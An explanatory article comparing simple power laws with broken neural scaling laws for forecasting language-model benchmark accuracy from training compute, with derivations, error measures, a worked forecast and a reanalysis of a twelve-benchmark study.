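# Choosing between a simple power law and a broken scaling law to extrapolate benchmark error from training compute

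## Scaling curves, held-out runs and measures of error

In machine learning, a scaling law is an equation that relates a model's performance to the resources used to train it. Developers train a series of small models, fit a curve to the results, and use it to predict how well a much larger model will perform before they pay to train it. The horizontal axis is often training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. The vertical axis may be a score on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions with known answers.

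The forecast depends on which equation the developer fits. A simple power law has two or three adjustable constants and one rate of improvement. A broken neural scaling law, or broken law, smoothly joins several power laws, so the rate of improvement can change at one or more breaks. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022) proposed broken laws in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* and found that they forecast better than simpler curves on most of the tasks they tried. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, compared a broken law with a different simple law on twelve language-model benchmarks and found that the simple law did slightly better on average. When does allowing breaks improve a forecast, and when does it make the forecast worse?

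### Compute, accuracy and guessing

Training compute is usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOPs. Training a language model takes about six FLOPs per parameter per token, where parameters are the model's adjustable numbers and tokens are the word fragments it trains on. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) derives this rule by counting operations. Running the model on one token takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and the backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, takes about twice as many operations. The largest model in the Apple study has 17.58 billion parameters and trained on 357.4 billion tokens, so its training took about 6 × 17.58 billion × 357.4 billion, or 3.77 × 10²² FLOPs.

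With the same compute budget, one can train a large model on few tokens or a small model on many, and the two may score differently. A curve plotted against compute alone therefore needs a rule for splitting the budget between model size and tokens. For their main comparison, Krajewski and colleagues used about 20 tokens per parameter, so compute is roughly 120 times the square of the parameter count and each budget corresponds to one model size.

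Accuracy is the share of benchmark items that a model gets right, and the error rate is one minus accuracy. On multiple-choice questions, the guessing level, which is the accuracy of a model that knows nothing, should be 25% with four options and 50% with two, but it can differ slightly in practice. Krajewski and colleagues estimated it by averaging the scores of ten tiny models, each trained on less than 10¹⁷ FLOPs. They got 29.1% on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, 21.5% on the harder ARC-Challenge, and 53% on PIQA, a set of two-option questions about everyday physical situations. They assumed a guessing level of zero on benchmarks where the model has to produce the answer itself, such as the arithmetic word problems of GSM8K.

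To put these benchmarks on one footing they rescaled the multiple-choice scores:

chance-normalised accuracy = (accuracy − guessing level) / (1 − guessing level)

Guessing now scores 0 and a perfect model scores 1. An accuracy of 80% on PIQA becomes (0.80 − 0.53) / 0.47, or about 0.57.

### Why a power law is a straight line

In a power law the quantity of interest is proportional to compute raised to a fixed power. For something that falls as compute C grows, such as an error rate y, the equation is

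y = b C^(−c)

with b and c positive. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

log y = log b − c log C

which is the equation of a straight line in log C, with slope −c. A log-log plot does this graphically: equal distances along either axis stand for equal multiplications, not equal additions. Every tenfold increase in compute multiplies y by the same factor, 10^(−c), wherever on the line one starts.

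When the exponent is small, lowering the loss takes a large increase in compute. Kaplan and colleagues measured the loss of language models, which is how poorly they predict the next token, and found an exponent of about 0.050 when compute was well divided between model size and data. With that exponent, ten times the compute lowers the loss by 11%, and halving the loss takes 2²⁰ (about a million) times the compute.

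Many simple power laws add a constant a, giving y = a + bC^(−c), to represent error that no amount of compute will remove. On a log-log plot, this constant makes the line bend and level off at a. At a break, the line instead changes to a steeper or shallower slope and continues.

### From test error to benchmark scores

Forecasting with power laws predates large language models. *Learning Curves* (Cortes, Jackel and colleagues, 1993) came out of work at AT&T Bell Laboratories on classifiers for handwritten digits, where there was little time to train many candidate designs on a full database. Training every candidate on a small sample and keeping the best is risky, because the ranking can change with the amount of training data. In the paper's illustration, the candidate that is best at 10,000 training examples is no longer best once the database exceeds 15,000.

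Cortes and colleagues addressed this by modeling the error on new examples as a + b/l^α, where l is the size of the training set, and the error on the training examples themselves as a − b/l^α. The two errors then sum to the constant 2a and differ by 2b/l^α, which is a straight line on a log-log plot, so two straight-line fits yield all three constants. They fitted a simple classifier on training sets of up to 2,560 examples and successfully extrapolated the curves to 15,360. They also took three measurements of a modified version of LeNet, an early neural network for reading digits, and forecast that its error at 60,000 examples would be less than half that of the original network. They made this forecast to decide whether the new design was worth three weeks of training. When they ran the training, the measured error agreed well with the forecast.

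In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) at Baidu extended the idea to modern networks. They trained models for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition on datasets that roughly doubled in size at each step, and found that error followed a power law in all four fields. The exponents were mostly between 0.07 and 0.35, whereas theory had led them to expect 0.5 or 1. They also described three regions of the full curve, which matter for the choice between simple and broken laws. With very little data, error stays flat near the level of random guessing. It then falls as a power law. Eventually it should level off again at an error that more data cannot remove, though they reached this region only on toy problems.

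Hestness and colleagues found a clear flat start on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. With fewer than about 25 training images per category, the error stayed near 99.9%, the rate expected from guessing. With more images, the same family of models had a power-law exponent of 0.309 when only the first answer counted and 0.488 when any of the top five did. The slope therefore depends partly on how performance is measured.

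Kaplan and colleagues made compute a standard horizontal axis for scaling curves. Their relation between loss and compute held over eight orders of magnitude with no visible bend at the upper end, although they noted that it must flatten before the loss reaches zero.

Loss is convenient for planning a training run, but it does not measure how many exam questions a model answers correctly. Benchmark scores are harder to forecast because they start at the level of guessing and cannot exceed 100%. Caballero and colleagues also point to tasks on which performance turns sharply upward or worsens for a while as scale increases. Krajewski and colleagues recount that OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 describes a power-law forecast of the average log pass rate on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, from runs with a thousand times less compute. Meta's Llama 3 team predicted a loss from compute and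 then accuracy from that loss. The Apple researchers fitted benchmark accuracy directly to compute.

### How to test a forecast

A developer who has already trained both small and large models can check a scaling law without waiting for the next model. The developer picks a compute budget as the cut-off and fits the curve only to runs below it. The runs above it are held out, and the developer compares their measured scores with the curve's predictions. Krajewski and colleagues set their main cut-off at 6 × 10²¹ FLOPs and fitted the curve to runs from 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs up to that cut-off.

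Such a test gets harder as the extrapolation ratio grows. This ratio is the compute of a held-out run divided by the largest compute in the fit. In the Apple study, the largest run below the cut-off took 5.80 × 10²¹ FLOPs and the largest held-out run took 3.77 × 10²², a ratio of 6.5 (reported as 6.7 in the study). Suppose a fitted power law is exactly right at the largest run below the cut-off, but its exponent is off by 0.02. At a ratio of r, its prediction is off by a factor of r^0.02, which is about 4% at a ratio of 6.5 and about 15% at a ratio of 1,000. A curve that passes the test at the smaller ratio may therefore still be too inaccurate at the larger one.

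The comparison has to use held-out runs because closeness to the small runs proves rather little. *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision* makes this its starting point: *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision* (2022) insists that a scaling law has to extrapolate accurately and not merely interpolate. Take two curves for an error rate, with compute measured in multiples of the smallest run:

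y = 0.5 C^(−0.1)

y = 0.2 + 0.3 C^(−0.208)

Between C = 1 and C = 100, the two curves differ by at most about 1.2 percentage points. A benchmark of 1,000 questions has a sampling error of about 1.5 points at these scores, so it would be hard to distinguish the curves using a handful of small runs. The gap is 2 points at C = 1,000 and 4.5 points at C = 10,000, and it keeps growing because the first curve approaches zero and the second approaches 20%.

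A broken law has more constants to fit than a simple power law. Caballero and colleagues acknowledge that, with enough segments, it can fit any smooth curve well, so a close fit alone is no evidence for it. In the Apple comparison, on a group of multiple-choice benchmarks, the broken law fit the small runs more closely than the simple law did but predicted the large ones less accurately.

Choosing the right family of curve also doesn't guarantee a good forecast, because the small runs may contain no information about how the curve changes later. Caballero and colleagues trained small networks to add four-digit numbers and found a sharp break at a training-set size of about 415 examples. Their broken law could predict the rest of the curve only when the fit included runs with at least 720 examples. When they repeated the exercise on simulated data without noise, they still needed points up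 to about 415, so more small runs would not have helped.

### Three measures of error

Suppose n held-out runs have measured values y₁ to yₙ and predicted values ŷ₁ to ŷₙ. The two main studies summarise the prediction errors in three ways.

Mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of the gap:

MAE = (1/n) Σ |ŷᵢ − yᵢ|

Mean relative error (MRE) divides each gap by the measured value before averaging:

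MRE = (100%/n) Σ |ŷᵢ − yᵢ| / yᵢ

Root mean squared log error (RMSLE) works on the logarithms:

RMSLE = √[ (1/n) Σ (log yᵢ − log ŷᵢ)² ]

With natural logarithms, log ŷ − log y is close to (ŷ − y)/y when the miss is small, so RMSLE behaves much like a relative error. An RMSLE of 0.02 means a typical miss of about 2% of the measured value, though squaring gives large misses extra weight.

MAE is the same for accuracy and the error rate, because a forecast that is two points too low on one is two points too high on the other. Relative and logarithmic measures depend on which of the two is used. If a model scores 90% and the forecast was 88%, the relative error is 2.2% for accuracy but 20% for the error rate, where the forecast was 12% and the true value was 10%. The table shows the same two-point miss at other levels.

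| Measured accuracy | Predicted accuracy | Relative error in accuracy | Relative error in error rate | Log error in error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 88% | 2.2% | 20% | 0.182 |
| 50% | 48% | 4.0% | 4.0% | 0.039 |
| 10% | 8% | 20% | 2.2% | 0.022 |

Which curve has the lower MRE can depend on whether it is computed on accuracy or on the error rate. For example, suppose two held-out runs have true accuracies of 50% and 90%. One curve predicts 45% and 90%, and a second predicts 50% and 87%. On accuracy, the second curve is better, with an MRE of 1.7% against 5%. On the error rate, the first curve is better, with an MRE of 5% against 15%, because the second curve's three-point miss is large relative to a true error rate of only 10%.

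Krajewski and colleagues report MAE and MRE on accuracy, while Caballero and colleagues report RMSLE, which they compute on error rates for their image-classification and language benchmarks. Their averages therefore cannot be compared directly. For a model with 90% accuracy, an MRE of 2% in accuracy is a miss of 1.8 percentage points, while an RMSLE of 0.02 in the error rate is a miss of 0.2 percentage points.

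## What the two formulas say about accuracy

The two main studies each compare a broken law with a simple power law, but they use different simple power laws. Caballero and colleagues used equations for the error rate, which have no bend. Krajewski and colleagues used an equation for the logarithm of accuracy, which traces an S on a plot of accuracy against the logarithm of compute. Below, C is training compute in FLOPs and all logarithms are natural.

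### Error-rate power laws

Caballero and colleagues give the two plainest forms the labels M1 and M2:

M1: y = b C^(−c)

M2: y = a + b C^(−c)

Here y is the error rate. M1 is the straight line of slope −c on a log-log plot. M2 adds the error a that no amount of compute removes, and it becomes straight only once one subtracts a from y, as the textbook-style treatment in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) sets out:

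log(y − a) = log b − c log C

The limit a is not known beforehand, so the fit has to estimate it together with the exponent, and a change in one can offset a change in the other. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) reports this problem when fitting M2 to the loss of language models. The data did not determine a single exponent, because each assumed limit gave a different one.

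Neither form can produce the S-shaped accuracy curve of a benchmark on which small models guess, mid-sized models improve quickly and large models level off. Differentiating M2 with respect to log C gives −bcC^(−c), and differentiating again gives bc²C^(−c), which never changes sign. If the error rate falls towards a limit, accuracy therefore rises fastest at the start and ever more slowly afterwards.

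Caballero and colleagues prove the corresponding result for compute on a linear axis. They add that M1 and M2 cannot reverse direction either, so they cannot describe an error rate that worsens for a while before it improves. Two other formulas in their comparison, M3 and M4, are more flexible. M3, y = a + b(C + d)^(−c), stays flat while C is well below d and then becomes a power law, so it is S-shaped against log compute but not against compute itself. M4, which includes a guessing level as well as a limit, can have an inflection even on linear axes, but of the five formulas only the broken law can also reverse direction.

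### The broken law

The general equation multiplies a power law by one extra factor for every break:

y = a + b C^(−c₀) × ∏ᵢ₌₁ⁿ [1 + (C/dᵢ)^(1/fᵢ)]^(−cᵢfᵢ)

With n = 0 the product disappears and the equation is M2. Each break brings three more constants, as *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) also counts them, so a curve with n breaks has 3 + 3n. Krajewski and colleagues used one break and hence six constants:

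y = a + b C^(−c₀) [1 + (C/d₁)^(1/f₁)]^(−c₁f₁)

| Constant | What it does |
|---|---|
| a | The value y approaches with unlimited compute, provided the last exponent is positive |
| b | Raises or lowers the curve on a log-log plot without changing its slopes |
| c₀ | Exponent of the first segment, whose slope is −c₀ |
| c₁ | Change in the exponent, so that the second segment has slope −(c₀ + c₁) |
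| d₁ | The compute at which the break is centred |
| f₁ | The width of the break: a sharp corner near zero, a slow turn at large values |

To see where the straight segments come from, subtract a and take logarithms:

log(y − a) = log b − c₀ log C − c₁f₁ log[1 + (C/d₁)^(1/f₁)]

Far below the break, C/d₁ is tiny and the last logarithm is close to log 1 = 0, leaving a line of slope −c₀. Far above it, the 1 inside the bracket is negligible. The last term then becomes −c₁(log C − log d₁), since f₁ cancels, and the slope is −(c₀ + c₁). Improvement speeds up after the break if c₁ is positive and slows down if it is negative. When c₀ and c₀ + c₁ have opposite signs, the curve changes direction, so a broken law can describe performance that gets worse before it gets better.

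Between the two segments the slope changes gradually. With s = (C/d₁)^(1/f₁), it equals

−c₀ − c₁ s/(1 + s)

which is exactly halfway through its change at C = d₁. Going from 10% to 90% of the change takes an 81^f₁-fold increase in compute. That is a factor of 1.6 if f₁ is 0.1, a factor of 81 if f₁ is 1, and a factor of about 43 million if f₁ is 4.

In the Apple fits, the six constants of the one-break law describe a gentle curve, not a sudden change at a particular compute budget. When Krajewski and colleagues fitted the law to all their runs, the break point d₁ was beyond the largest run on all twelve benchmarks. On ARC-Challenge it was about 6 × 10²³ FLOPs, sixteen times the compute of the largest model. The width of that break was 2.17, which spreads the change of slope over a 14,000-fold range of compute, slightly more than the whole range from the smallest run in the fit to the largest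 run in the study.

Krajewski and colleagues fit the broken law to accuracy, whereas Caballero and colleagues, on their benchmark tasks, fit it to the error rate. Both choices allow the same curves because a and b may have either sign. If accuracy follows a broken law with limit a, the error rate follows one with limit 1 − a and the sign of b reversed. *Logarithmic-time Schedules* uses the name "broken power law" for a different equation, the sum a + bC^(−c) + eC^(−f). In such a sum, the term that shrinks more slowly eventually dominates, so the curve can only go from steeper to shallower, whereas Caballero's equation also allows the reverse.

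### The log-accuracy power law

The simple law in the Apple study is

−log Q = A / C^α

or equivalently Q = exp(−A C^(−α)), with A and α both positive. For tests where the model produces its own answer, Q is plain accuracy. For multiple-choice tests it is chance-normalised accuracy, and the forecast has to be converted back at the end: with a guessing level g, accuracy is g + (1 − g)Q. Taking logarithms a second time gives

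log(−log Q) = log A − α log C

so two constants define a straight line, just as they do for M1, but with a different quantity on the vertical axis. The abstract of the version Krajewski and colleagues published in 2026 accordingly calls it a two-parameter law. Multiple-choice tests need a third number, the guessing level, but that comes from the separate set of tiny models and not from the fit.

Normalisation also restricts the law to models that score above chance. At or below chance, the normalised accuracy Q is zero or negative, so −log Q is undefined. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) attaches the same condition to a two-parameter law that fits accuracy directly.

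OpenAI had used a similar formula for its coding forecast, given in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) as −E[log(pass rate)] = αC^(−k), where E is an average over problems. This formula takes the logarithm of each problem's pass rate before averaging. Suppose a model solves one problem 90% of the time and another 10% of the time. The average of the two negative logarithms is 1.20, which corresponds to a pass rate of 30%. The model's actual average pass rate is 50%, which has a negative logarithm of 0.69. OpenAI's version therefore gives hard problems much more weight, and a single problem that the model never solves makes the average infinite. The Apple version takes the logarithm of the overall score, so it needs only the number that benchmarks normally report.

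**Where the S comes from.** Write u for −log Q, so that u = A C^(−α) and Q = e^(−u). As compute grows, u shrinks towards zero. Since the derivative of u with respect to log C is −αu, the slope of the accuracy curve is

dQ/d(log C) = αu e^(−u) = αQ log(1/Q)

Differentiating once more gives

d²Q/d(log C)² = α² u e^(−u) (u − 1)

This is positive while u is above 1 and negative once u is below 1, so accuracy accelerates until u = 1 and decelerates afterwards. The inflection is at C = A^(1/α), where Q = 1/e, or about 0.37. That normalised accuracy corresponds to a score of 52.6% on a four-option test with a guessing level of 25%, and 68.4% on a two-option test with a guessing level of 50%. The curve is steepest at the inflection, where its slope is α/e. With α = 0.21, normalised accuracy rises there by about 0.18 for every tenfold increase in compute.

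Krajewski and colleagues rejected a power law without a break because it would be strictly concave in C, while measured accuracy on ARC-Easy and on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the likeliest continuation of a passage, curves upward at low budgets and downward at high ones. This argument works when accuracy is plotted against log compute, where M2 is either concave throughout or convex throughout, while the log-accuracy law is convex at first and then concave. It doesn't work when accuracy is plotted against C on a linear axis, because their own law has its inflection at Q = exp(−1 − 1/α), which is about 0.3% for α = 0.21, and is concave everywhere above that.

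Outside machine learning, this shape is called a Gompertz curve and has long been used to describe growth and mortality. *Simulations in statistical physics and biology* recommends it for growth data whose inflection comes early, whereas a logistic curve's inflection is midway between floor and ceiling. Some benchmark forecasters favor the logistic curve. *Universal scaling law* (2026) fits a power law to log[(accuracy − g)/(1 − accuracy)], where g is again the floor, and notes that the result resembles a logistic curve in raw accuracy.

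A good fit does not show which S-curve is right. *EdgeBench* (2026), which studies scores that improve with time spent learning in an environment, compared several S-curves and found that they fit almost equally well. It chose the logistic because that curve's equation for the rate of progress matched the mechanism the paper proposes. Krajewski and colleagues have no such argument for the Gompertz curve. They present it as an empirical regularity and say that it still needs an explanation, perhaps the mix of easy and hard questions in a test.

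The fitted values place the twelve benchmarks at very different points on this curve. The study's table labels its columns A and α, but the entries reproduce the measured accuracies only when read as e^(−α) and log A. On that reading, α ranges from about 0.13 on WebQS, a set of factual questions, to 0.37 on GSM8K. The inflection falls near 1.1 × 10²⁰ FLOPs on ARC-Easy, well inside the range of the small runs. It falls near 5 × 10²¹ on GSM8K, just below the main cut-off, and near 1.6 × 10²² on HumanEval, above the cut-off. A developer forecasting HumanEval from runs below the cut-off therefore sees only the accelerating part of the curve and relies on the equation to predict the slowdown.

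**Why it is not M1 in disguise.** Close to the ceiling the two simple laws do agree. The expansion

−log Q = (1 − Q) + (1 − Q)²/2 + (1 − Q)³/3 + …

has the error rate as its first term, and when Q is near 1 the rest is negligible. At Q = 0.9 the left side is 0.105 and the error rate 0.100. So for a strong model the law reads 1 − Q ≈ A/C^α, which is M1 with exponent α. At Q = 0.5 the two sides are 0.69 and 0.50, and the resemblance has gone.

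One can put a number on the difference by asking what slope the log-accuracy law has on a log-log plot of the error rate. Its local exponent is

α u/(e^u − 1)

which comes to 26% of α when normalised accuracy is 0.1, 69% at 0.5 and 95% at 0.9. The error rate starts out flat at the level of guessing and then falls along a line that steepens until its slope reaches −α. M1 has a single slope throughout. Without any constant for a break, the log-accuracy law thus contains one slow bend of the kind a broken law has to estimate, and the bend always has the same form. The finding of 2022 that broken laws usually beat M1 and M2 does not carry over to this law, which was not among the curves that Caballero and colleagues tested.

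Unlike a broken law, the simple power law cannot slow down and then speed up again, cannot fall, and can only have its inflection at 1/e. Whether having four fewer constants is worth these limits depends on how many small runs there are and how noisy they are.

### Floors and ceilings

Under the log-accuracy law, normalised accuracy goes to 0 as compute goes to zero and to 1 as compute goes to infinity, whatever the fitted parameters. Krajewski and colleagues defend the upper limit by arguing that a model could in principle answer every question correctly, whereas even a perfect model would have some loss because text is partly unpredictable.

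A broken law's behavior at very low and very high compute has to be estimated from the data. If c₀ is exactly zero, the curve starts flat at a + b, which Caballero and colleagues suggest for tasks with a guessing region. In the Apple fits c₀ is never exactly zero, so the curve is not constrained to level off at low compute. As compute decreases, the fitted accuracy for ARC-Easy falls to a minimum of about 36% near 1.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs, then climbs towards 85% as compute approaches zero. This does not harm forecasts for larger models, but problems at the high-compute end do, because those forecasts fall there.

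The estimated limit on accuracy, a, varies a great deal between benchmarks. For ARC-Challenge, the fit to all runs gives a = 0.589, which would cap accuracy at about 59% regardless of compute. For GSM8K it gives a = 1.517, or an eventual accuracy of 152%. The GSM8K curve is well-behaved over the measured range and passes 100% at about 2 × 10²³ FLOPs, roughly five times the compute of the largest run. Both values are better read as by-products of matching the curvature of the data than as estimates of what a model could achieve. Even if a were constrained to be at most 1, it would still have to be estimated from the data, and small runs far from the ceiling carry little information about it.

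A fixed ceiling of 100% has a defect of its own, which is that real tests contain questions with wrong or ambiguous answer keys. In an appendix, Krajewski and colleagues therefore add a third constant:

−log Q = A / C^α + E

The ceiling becomes Q_max = e^(−E), and the inflection moves down to Q_max/e. They fitted this version to runs below 6 × 10²¹ FLOPs. The estimated ceiling stayed at 1.000 on seven benchmarks, including ARC-Challenge, for which the broken law had put the limit at 59%. On three others it dropped to values they consider meaningful: 0.903 for PIQA, 0.912 for HellaSwag and 0.947 for LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. The estimates for the remaining two, WebQS and the pronoun-resolution test Winogrande, were 0.510 and 0.776. They think these two are unlikely to be correct, since every model in the fit scored far below a perfect score.

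Even one extra constant, such as the accuracy ceiling, is hard to estimate when the data stop well short of the range it describes. The recommended approach is to include the ceiling when the target model should come close to it, and to check the estimate against the number of faulty questions in the test. This is sensible, but someone has to read the questions to find the faulty ones.

### A worked forecast

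Suppose a developer has two models that took a four-option test, on which guessing scores 25%. The one trained on 10²⁰ FLOPs scored 47.5%, and the one trained on 6 × 10²¹ FLOPs scored 70%. The developer wants to predict the score of a model trained on 4 × 10²² FLOPs, an extrapolation ratio of 6.7 from the larger training run.

For the log-accuracy law, first normalise the scores. They become (0.475 − 0.25)/0.75 = 0.30 and (0.70 − 0.25)/0.75 = 0.60. Their negative logarithms are 1.204 and 0.511. Compute rose 60-fold between the two runs, so

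α = log(1.204/0.511) / log 60 = 0.857/4.094 ≈ 0.21

At the target, −log Q is 0.511 × 6.67^(−0.209) = 0.343, so Q = e^(−0.343) = 0.709. The forecast accuracy is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.709, or 78.2%.

For M1, the error rates are 0.525 and 0.30, which gives c = log(1.75)/log 60 ≈ 0.137. The predicted error at the target is 0.30 × 6.67^(−0.137) = 0.231, an accuracy of 76.9%. Normalising would give the same answer, because dividing every error rate by 0.75 does not change the exponent.

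The two forecasts differ by 1.3 points, which is about the size of the sampling error on a test of 1,000 questions. The log-accuracy law gives the higher forecast because its local exponent keeps rising, from 0.108 at the first run to 0.160 at the second, while M1's exponent lies between those values. The gap becomes clear only further from the two runs. At 6 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, a thousand times the compute of the second run, the log-accuracy law gives 91.5% and M1 gives 88.3%. The disagreement is much larger at low compute. At 10¹⁸ FLOPs, the log-accuracy law gives 28%, a little above random guessing, while M1 gives 1.5%, far below it.

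Other curves pass through the same two points:

| Curve | Exponent | Forecast at 4 × 10²² FLOPs |
|---|---|---|
| Log-accuracy law | α = 0.209 | 78.2% |
| Log-accuracy law, normalised ceiling of 0.9 | α = 0.243 | 77.3% |
| Logistic curve in log C, ceiling of 100% | 0.306 | 79.6% |
| M1 | c = 0.137 | 76.9% |
| M2, remaining error of 10% | c = 0.184 | 75.9% |
| M2, remaining error of 20% | c = 0.288 | 74.2% |
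| Sharp break at 6 × 10²¹, slower after | 0.137, then 0.05 | 72.7% |
| Sharp break at 6 × 10²¹, faster after | 0.137, then 0.25 | 81.3% |

The rows for M2 show the trade-off between limit and exponent. Two points cannot determine three constants, so the developer can pick any limit below 30% and find an exponent to match. Raising the assumed limit from 0% to 20% doubles the exponent but lowers the forecast by 2.7 points.

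The last two rows are broken laws with a = 0 and f₁ close to zero. Below 6 × 10²¹ FLOPs, both are identical to M1. Above it, the error falls as 0.30 × (C/(6 × 10²¹))^(−0.05) in one case and with an exponent of −0.25 in the other, which correspond to c₁ = −0.087 and c₁ = +0.113. The gap between them is almost nine points, wider than the gap between any two of the unbroken curves. More runs below the break would not narrow it, because the two curves are identical there. A more gradual break would slightly affect the small runs. With f₁ = 1, a tenth of the change in slope has already happened at one-ninth of the break's compute. In this example, that shifts the exponent by about 0.01, which the developer would have to detect through the noise in the small runs' scores.

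## A direct comparison on twelve benchmarks

Krajewski and colleagues fitted the log-accuracy law and a one-break broken law to small language models and used both to forecast the scores of larger ones. The log-accuracy law had the lower average error, but removing a single benchmark can change which law does better. The laws differed more clearly in the spread of their errors, with the broken law more often very accurate and also more often far off.

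### The models and the split

The Apple team ran 130 training experiments with decoder-only transformers, the standard design for models that generate text one token at a time. Depth and width grew together, from 2 layers with a width of 256 to 44 layers with a width of 5,632. The training data were 75% web text (DCLM), 15% computer code (Stack v2) and 10% mathematics problems with solutions (OpenMathReasoning). The team included code and mathematics to track those abilities. A second series of models, trained only on an older collection of web pages called C4, scored no better than guessing on the code and mathematics tests.

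The rest of the recipe followed fixed rules. The batch size, the amount of text the model processes before each adjustment, grew with the square root of the number of training tokens. Krajewski and colleagues tuned the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, on a small model and transferred the result to larger ones. Fixed rules make it less likely that a bend in the curve comes from a change in training method, but they also limit how widely the result applies. The researchers did not test other optimisers or mixture-of-experts models, in which only part of the network handles each token, and they warn that the exponents may depend on the recipe.

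The experiments cover five ratios of tokens to parameters, from 10 to 160. The comparison of the two laws uses models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. A count of the published experiment list gives 40 such runs in the fitting range, between 3 × 10¹⁸ and 6 × 10²¹ FLOPs. Of the 13 runs above that range, ten used about 20 tokens per parameter. These ten cover only eight distinct budgets, because the largest configuration appears three times. Adding these eight to the 40 in the fitting range gives the 48 distinct budgets that the team reports.

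The reported range, "up to 6.7x", describes only the largest held-out model. The eight held-out compute budgets are about 1.2, 1.4, 1.7, 2.1, 3.7, 4.4, 5.6 and 6.5 times that of the largest run in the fit, so half are within roughly a factor of two. The experiment tests forecasts for the next model or two in a series and gives little information about extrapolating compute by a factor of 100.

### Errors on the larger models

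Three of the twelve benchmarks have not come up so far. SciQ has multiple-choice science questions, TriviaQA has general-knowledge questions that the model answers in its own words, and LBPP has programming problems that are harder for these models than those in HumanEval. The table gives the errors on the held-out runs, with MAE in percentage points of accuracy. The last column is calculated from the two MRE columns, and a positive number means the log-accuracy law had the lower MRE.

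| Benchmark | MAE, log-accuracy law | MAE, broken law | MRE, log-accuracy law | MRE, broken law | Difference in MRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 1.86 | 5.55 | 2.37% | 7.00% | +4.63 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.68 | 1.55 | 1.30% | 2.86% | +1.56 |
| SciQ | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.55% | 0.49% | −0.06 |
| PIQA | 1.51 | 0.87 | 1.86% | 1.06% | −0.80 |
| HellaSwag | 2.98 | 1.73 | 3.74% | 2.15% | −1.59 |
| Winogrande | 1.19 | 3.63 | 1.64% | 4.93% | +3.29 |
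| WebQS | 1.66 | 0.33 | 7.28% | 1.46% | −5.82 |
| TriviaQA | 2.59 | 4.24 | 6.17% | 10.13% | +3.96 |
| LAMBADA | 2.58 | 0.43 | 3.45% | 0.58% | −2.87 |
| GSM8K | 5.59 | 8.07 | 9.67% | 13.90% | +4.23 |
| HumanEval | 1.71 | 2.93 | 5.11% | 8.29% | +3.18 |
| LBPP | 1.54 | 0.66 | 13.43% | 6.70% | −6.73 |
| **Average** | **2.03** | **2.54** | **4.72%** | **4.96%** | **+0.25** |

Krajewski and colleagues conclude that both laws extrapolate well and that theirs has a slightly lower error. That is a fair reading of the averages, but each law did better on six benchmarks, with no obvious division by subject or format. The log-accuracy law did better on HumanEval and the broken law on LBPP, although both are programming tests. The better law also differs between TriviaQA and WebQS, which both test factual knowledge.

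Some of the gaps are tiny. The log-accuracy law's lead of 1.2 percentage points on HumanEval equals about two of the benchmark's 164 problems. On SciQ the two laws differ by 0.06 points, or less than one question in a thousand.

The average difference in MRE, calculated from the table, is 0.25 percentage points, with a standard error of about 1.1 if one treats the twelve benchmarks as independent. A 95% interval runs from about −2.2 to +2.7, so a similar set of benchmarks could easily have favored either law. This interval is probably too narrow, because the same ten large models produced all twelve results and a peculiarity of one model could affect several scores.

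Dropping any one of ARC-Easy, GSM8K, TriviaQA, Winogrande or HumanEval would give the broken law the lower average MRE. Dropping LBPP would instead widen the log-accuracy law's lead to almost 0.9 points. Its lead in MAE is slightly more robust, because it remains when any single benchmark is dropped, though not when ARC-Easy and GSM8K are both dropped. That lead is 0.5 points, only about as large as its standard error.

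The log-accuracy law's errors vary less across the twelve benchmarks: the standard deviation of its MAE is 1.3 points, compared with 2.4 for the broken law. The broken law came within one point of measured accuracy on five benchmarks, and the log-accuracy law on only two. But the broken law also missed by more than three points on four benchmarks, while the log-accuracy law did so only on GSM8K. A developer who needs one forecast and cannot check it would have reason to prefer the log-accuracy law, even with equal averages.

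The broken law did worst relative to the simple power law on ARC-Easy. Judging by the curves the team later fitted to all its runs, accuracy rose by about 4 to 6 points between the largest of the small runs and the average held-out run. The broken law's predictions missed by 5.6 points on average, so a developer would have done about as well by assuming no improvement. Since the fitted curve should pass close to the last small runs, a miss that large means the curve either climbed much too fast or turned downward.

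The large errors on GSM8K have a different cause. Accuracy was improving faster on GSM8K than on the other benchmarks at this scale, which left more room for error. It rose from about 39% at the top of the fitting range to an average of about 58% on the held-out runs. Forecasts that miss by 5.6 or 8.1 points still capture more than half of that rise.

### The same misses as a share of the error rate

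MRE gives more weight to misses on benchmarks with low scores. On LBPP, the log-accuracy law misses by only 1.5 points, but accuracy was around 11%, so the relative error is the largest in its column.

The table's figures can be converted approximately to relative error in the error rate. Dividing a benchmark's MAE by its MRE gives the held-out models' typical accuracy, and subtracting that from one gives their error rate. On ARC-Easy, accuracy is about 79%, so the error rate is about 21%. The simple power law's miss of 1.86 points is about 9% of that error rate, and the broken law's miss of 5.55 points is about 26%.

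Averaged over the twelve benchmarks, the relative error in the error rate is roughly 6.5% for the log-accuracy law and 8% for the broken law. The gap is wider than before, but ARC-Easy accounts for practically all of it. Without that benchmark, both averages are about 6.4%. The conversion also moves LBPP from the log-accuracy law's worst result to one of its best, at under 2%, and makes HellaSwag its worst, at about 15%.

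The near-tie in the Apple table therefore depends partly on the measure. The log-accuracy law is visibly ahead when the comparison uses the error rate, but that lead comes from a single benchmark.

### Five multiple-choice benchmarks

A second table in the study appears more decisive, with an average MRE of 1.96% for the log-accuracy law and 2.71% for the broken law. Krajewski and colleagues describe these as averages over all benchmarks, but the twelve rows above give different means. The reported means and standard deviations match those for just five benchmarks: ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge, SciQ, PIQA and HellaSwag. These are the multiple-choice tests that the team scored with a method that adjusts for the length of the answer options.

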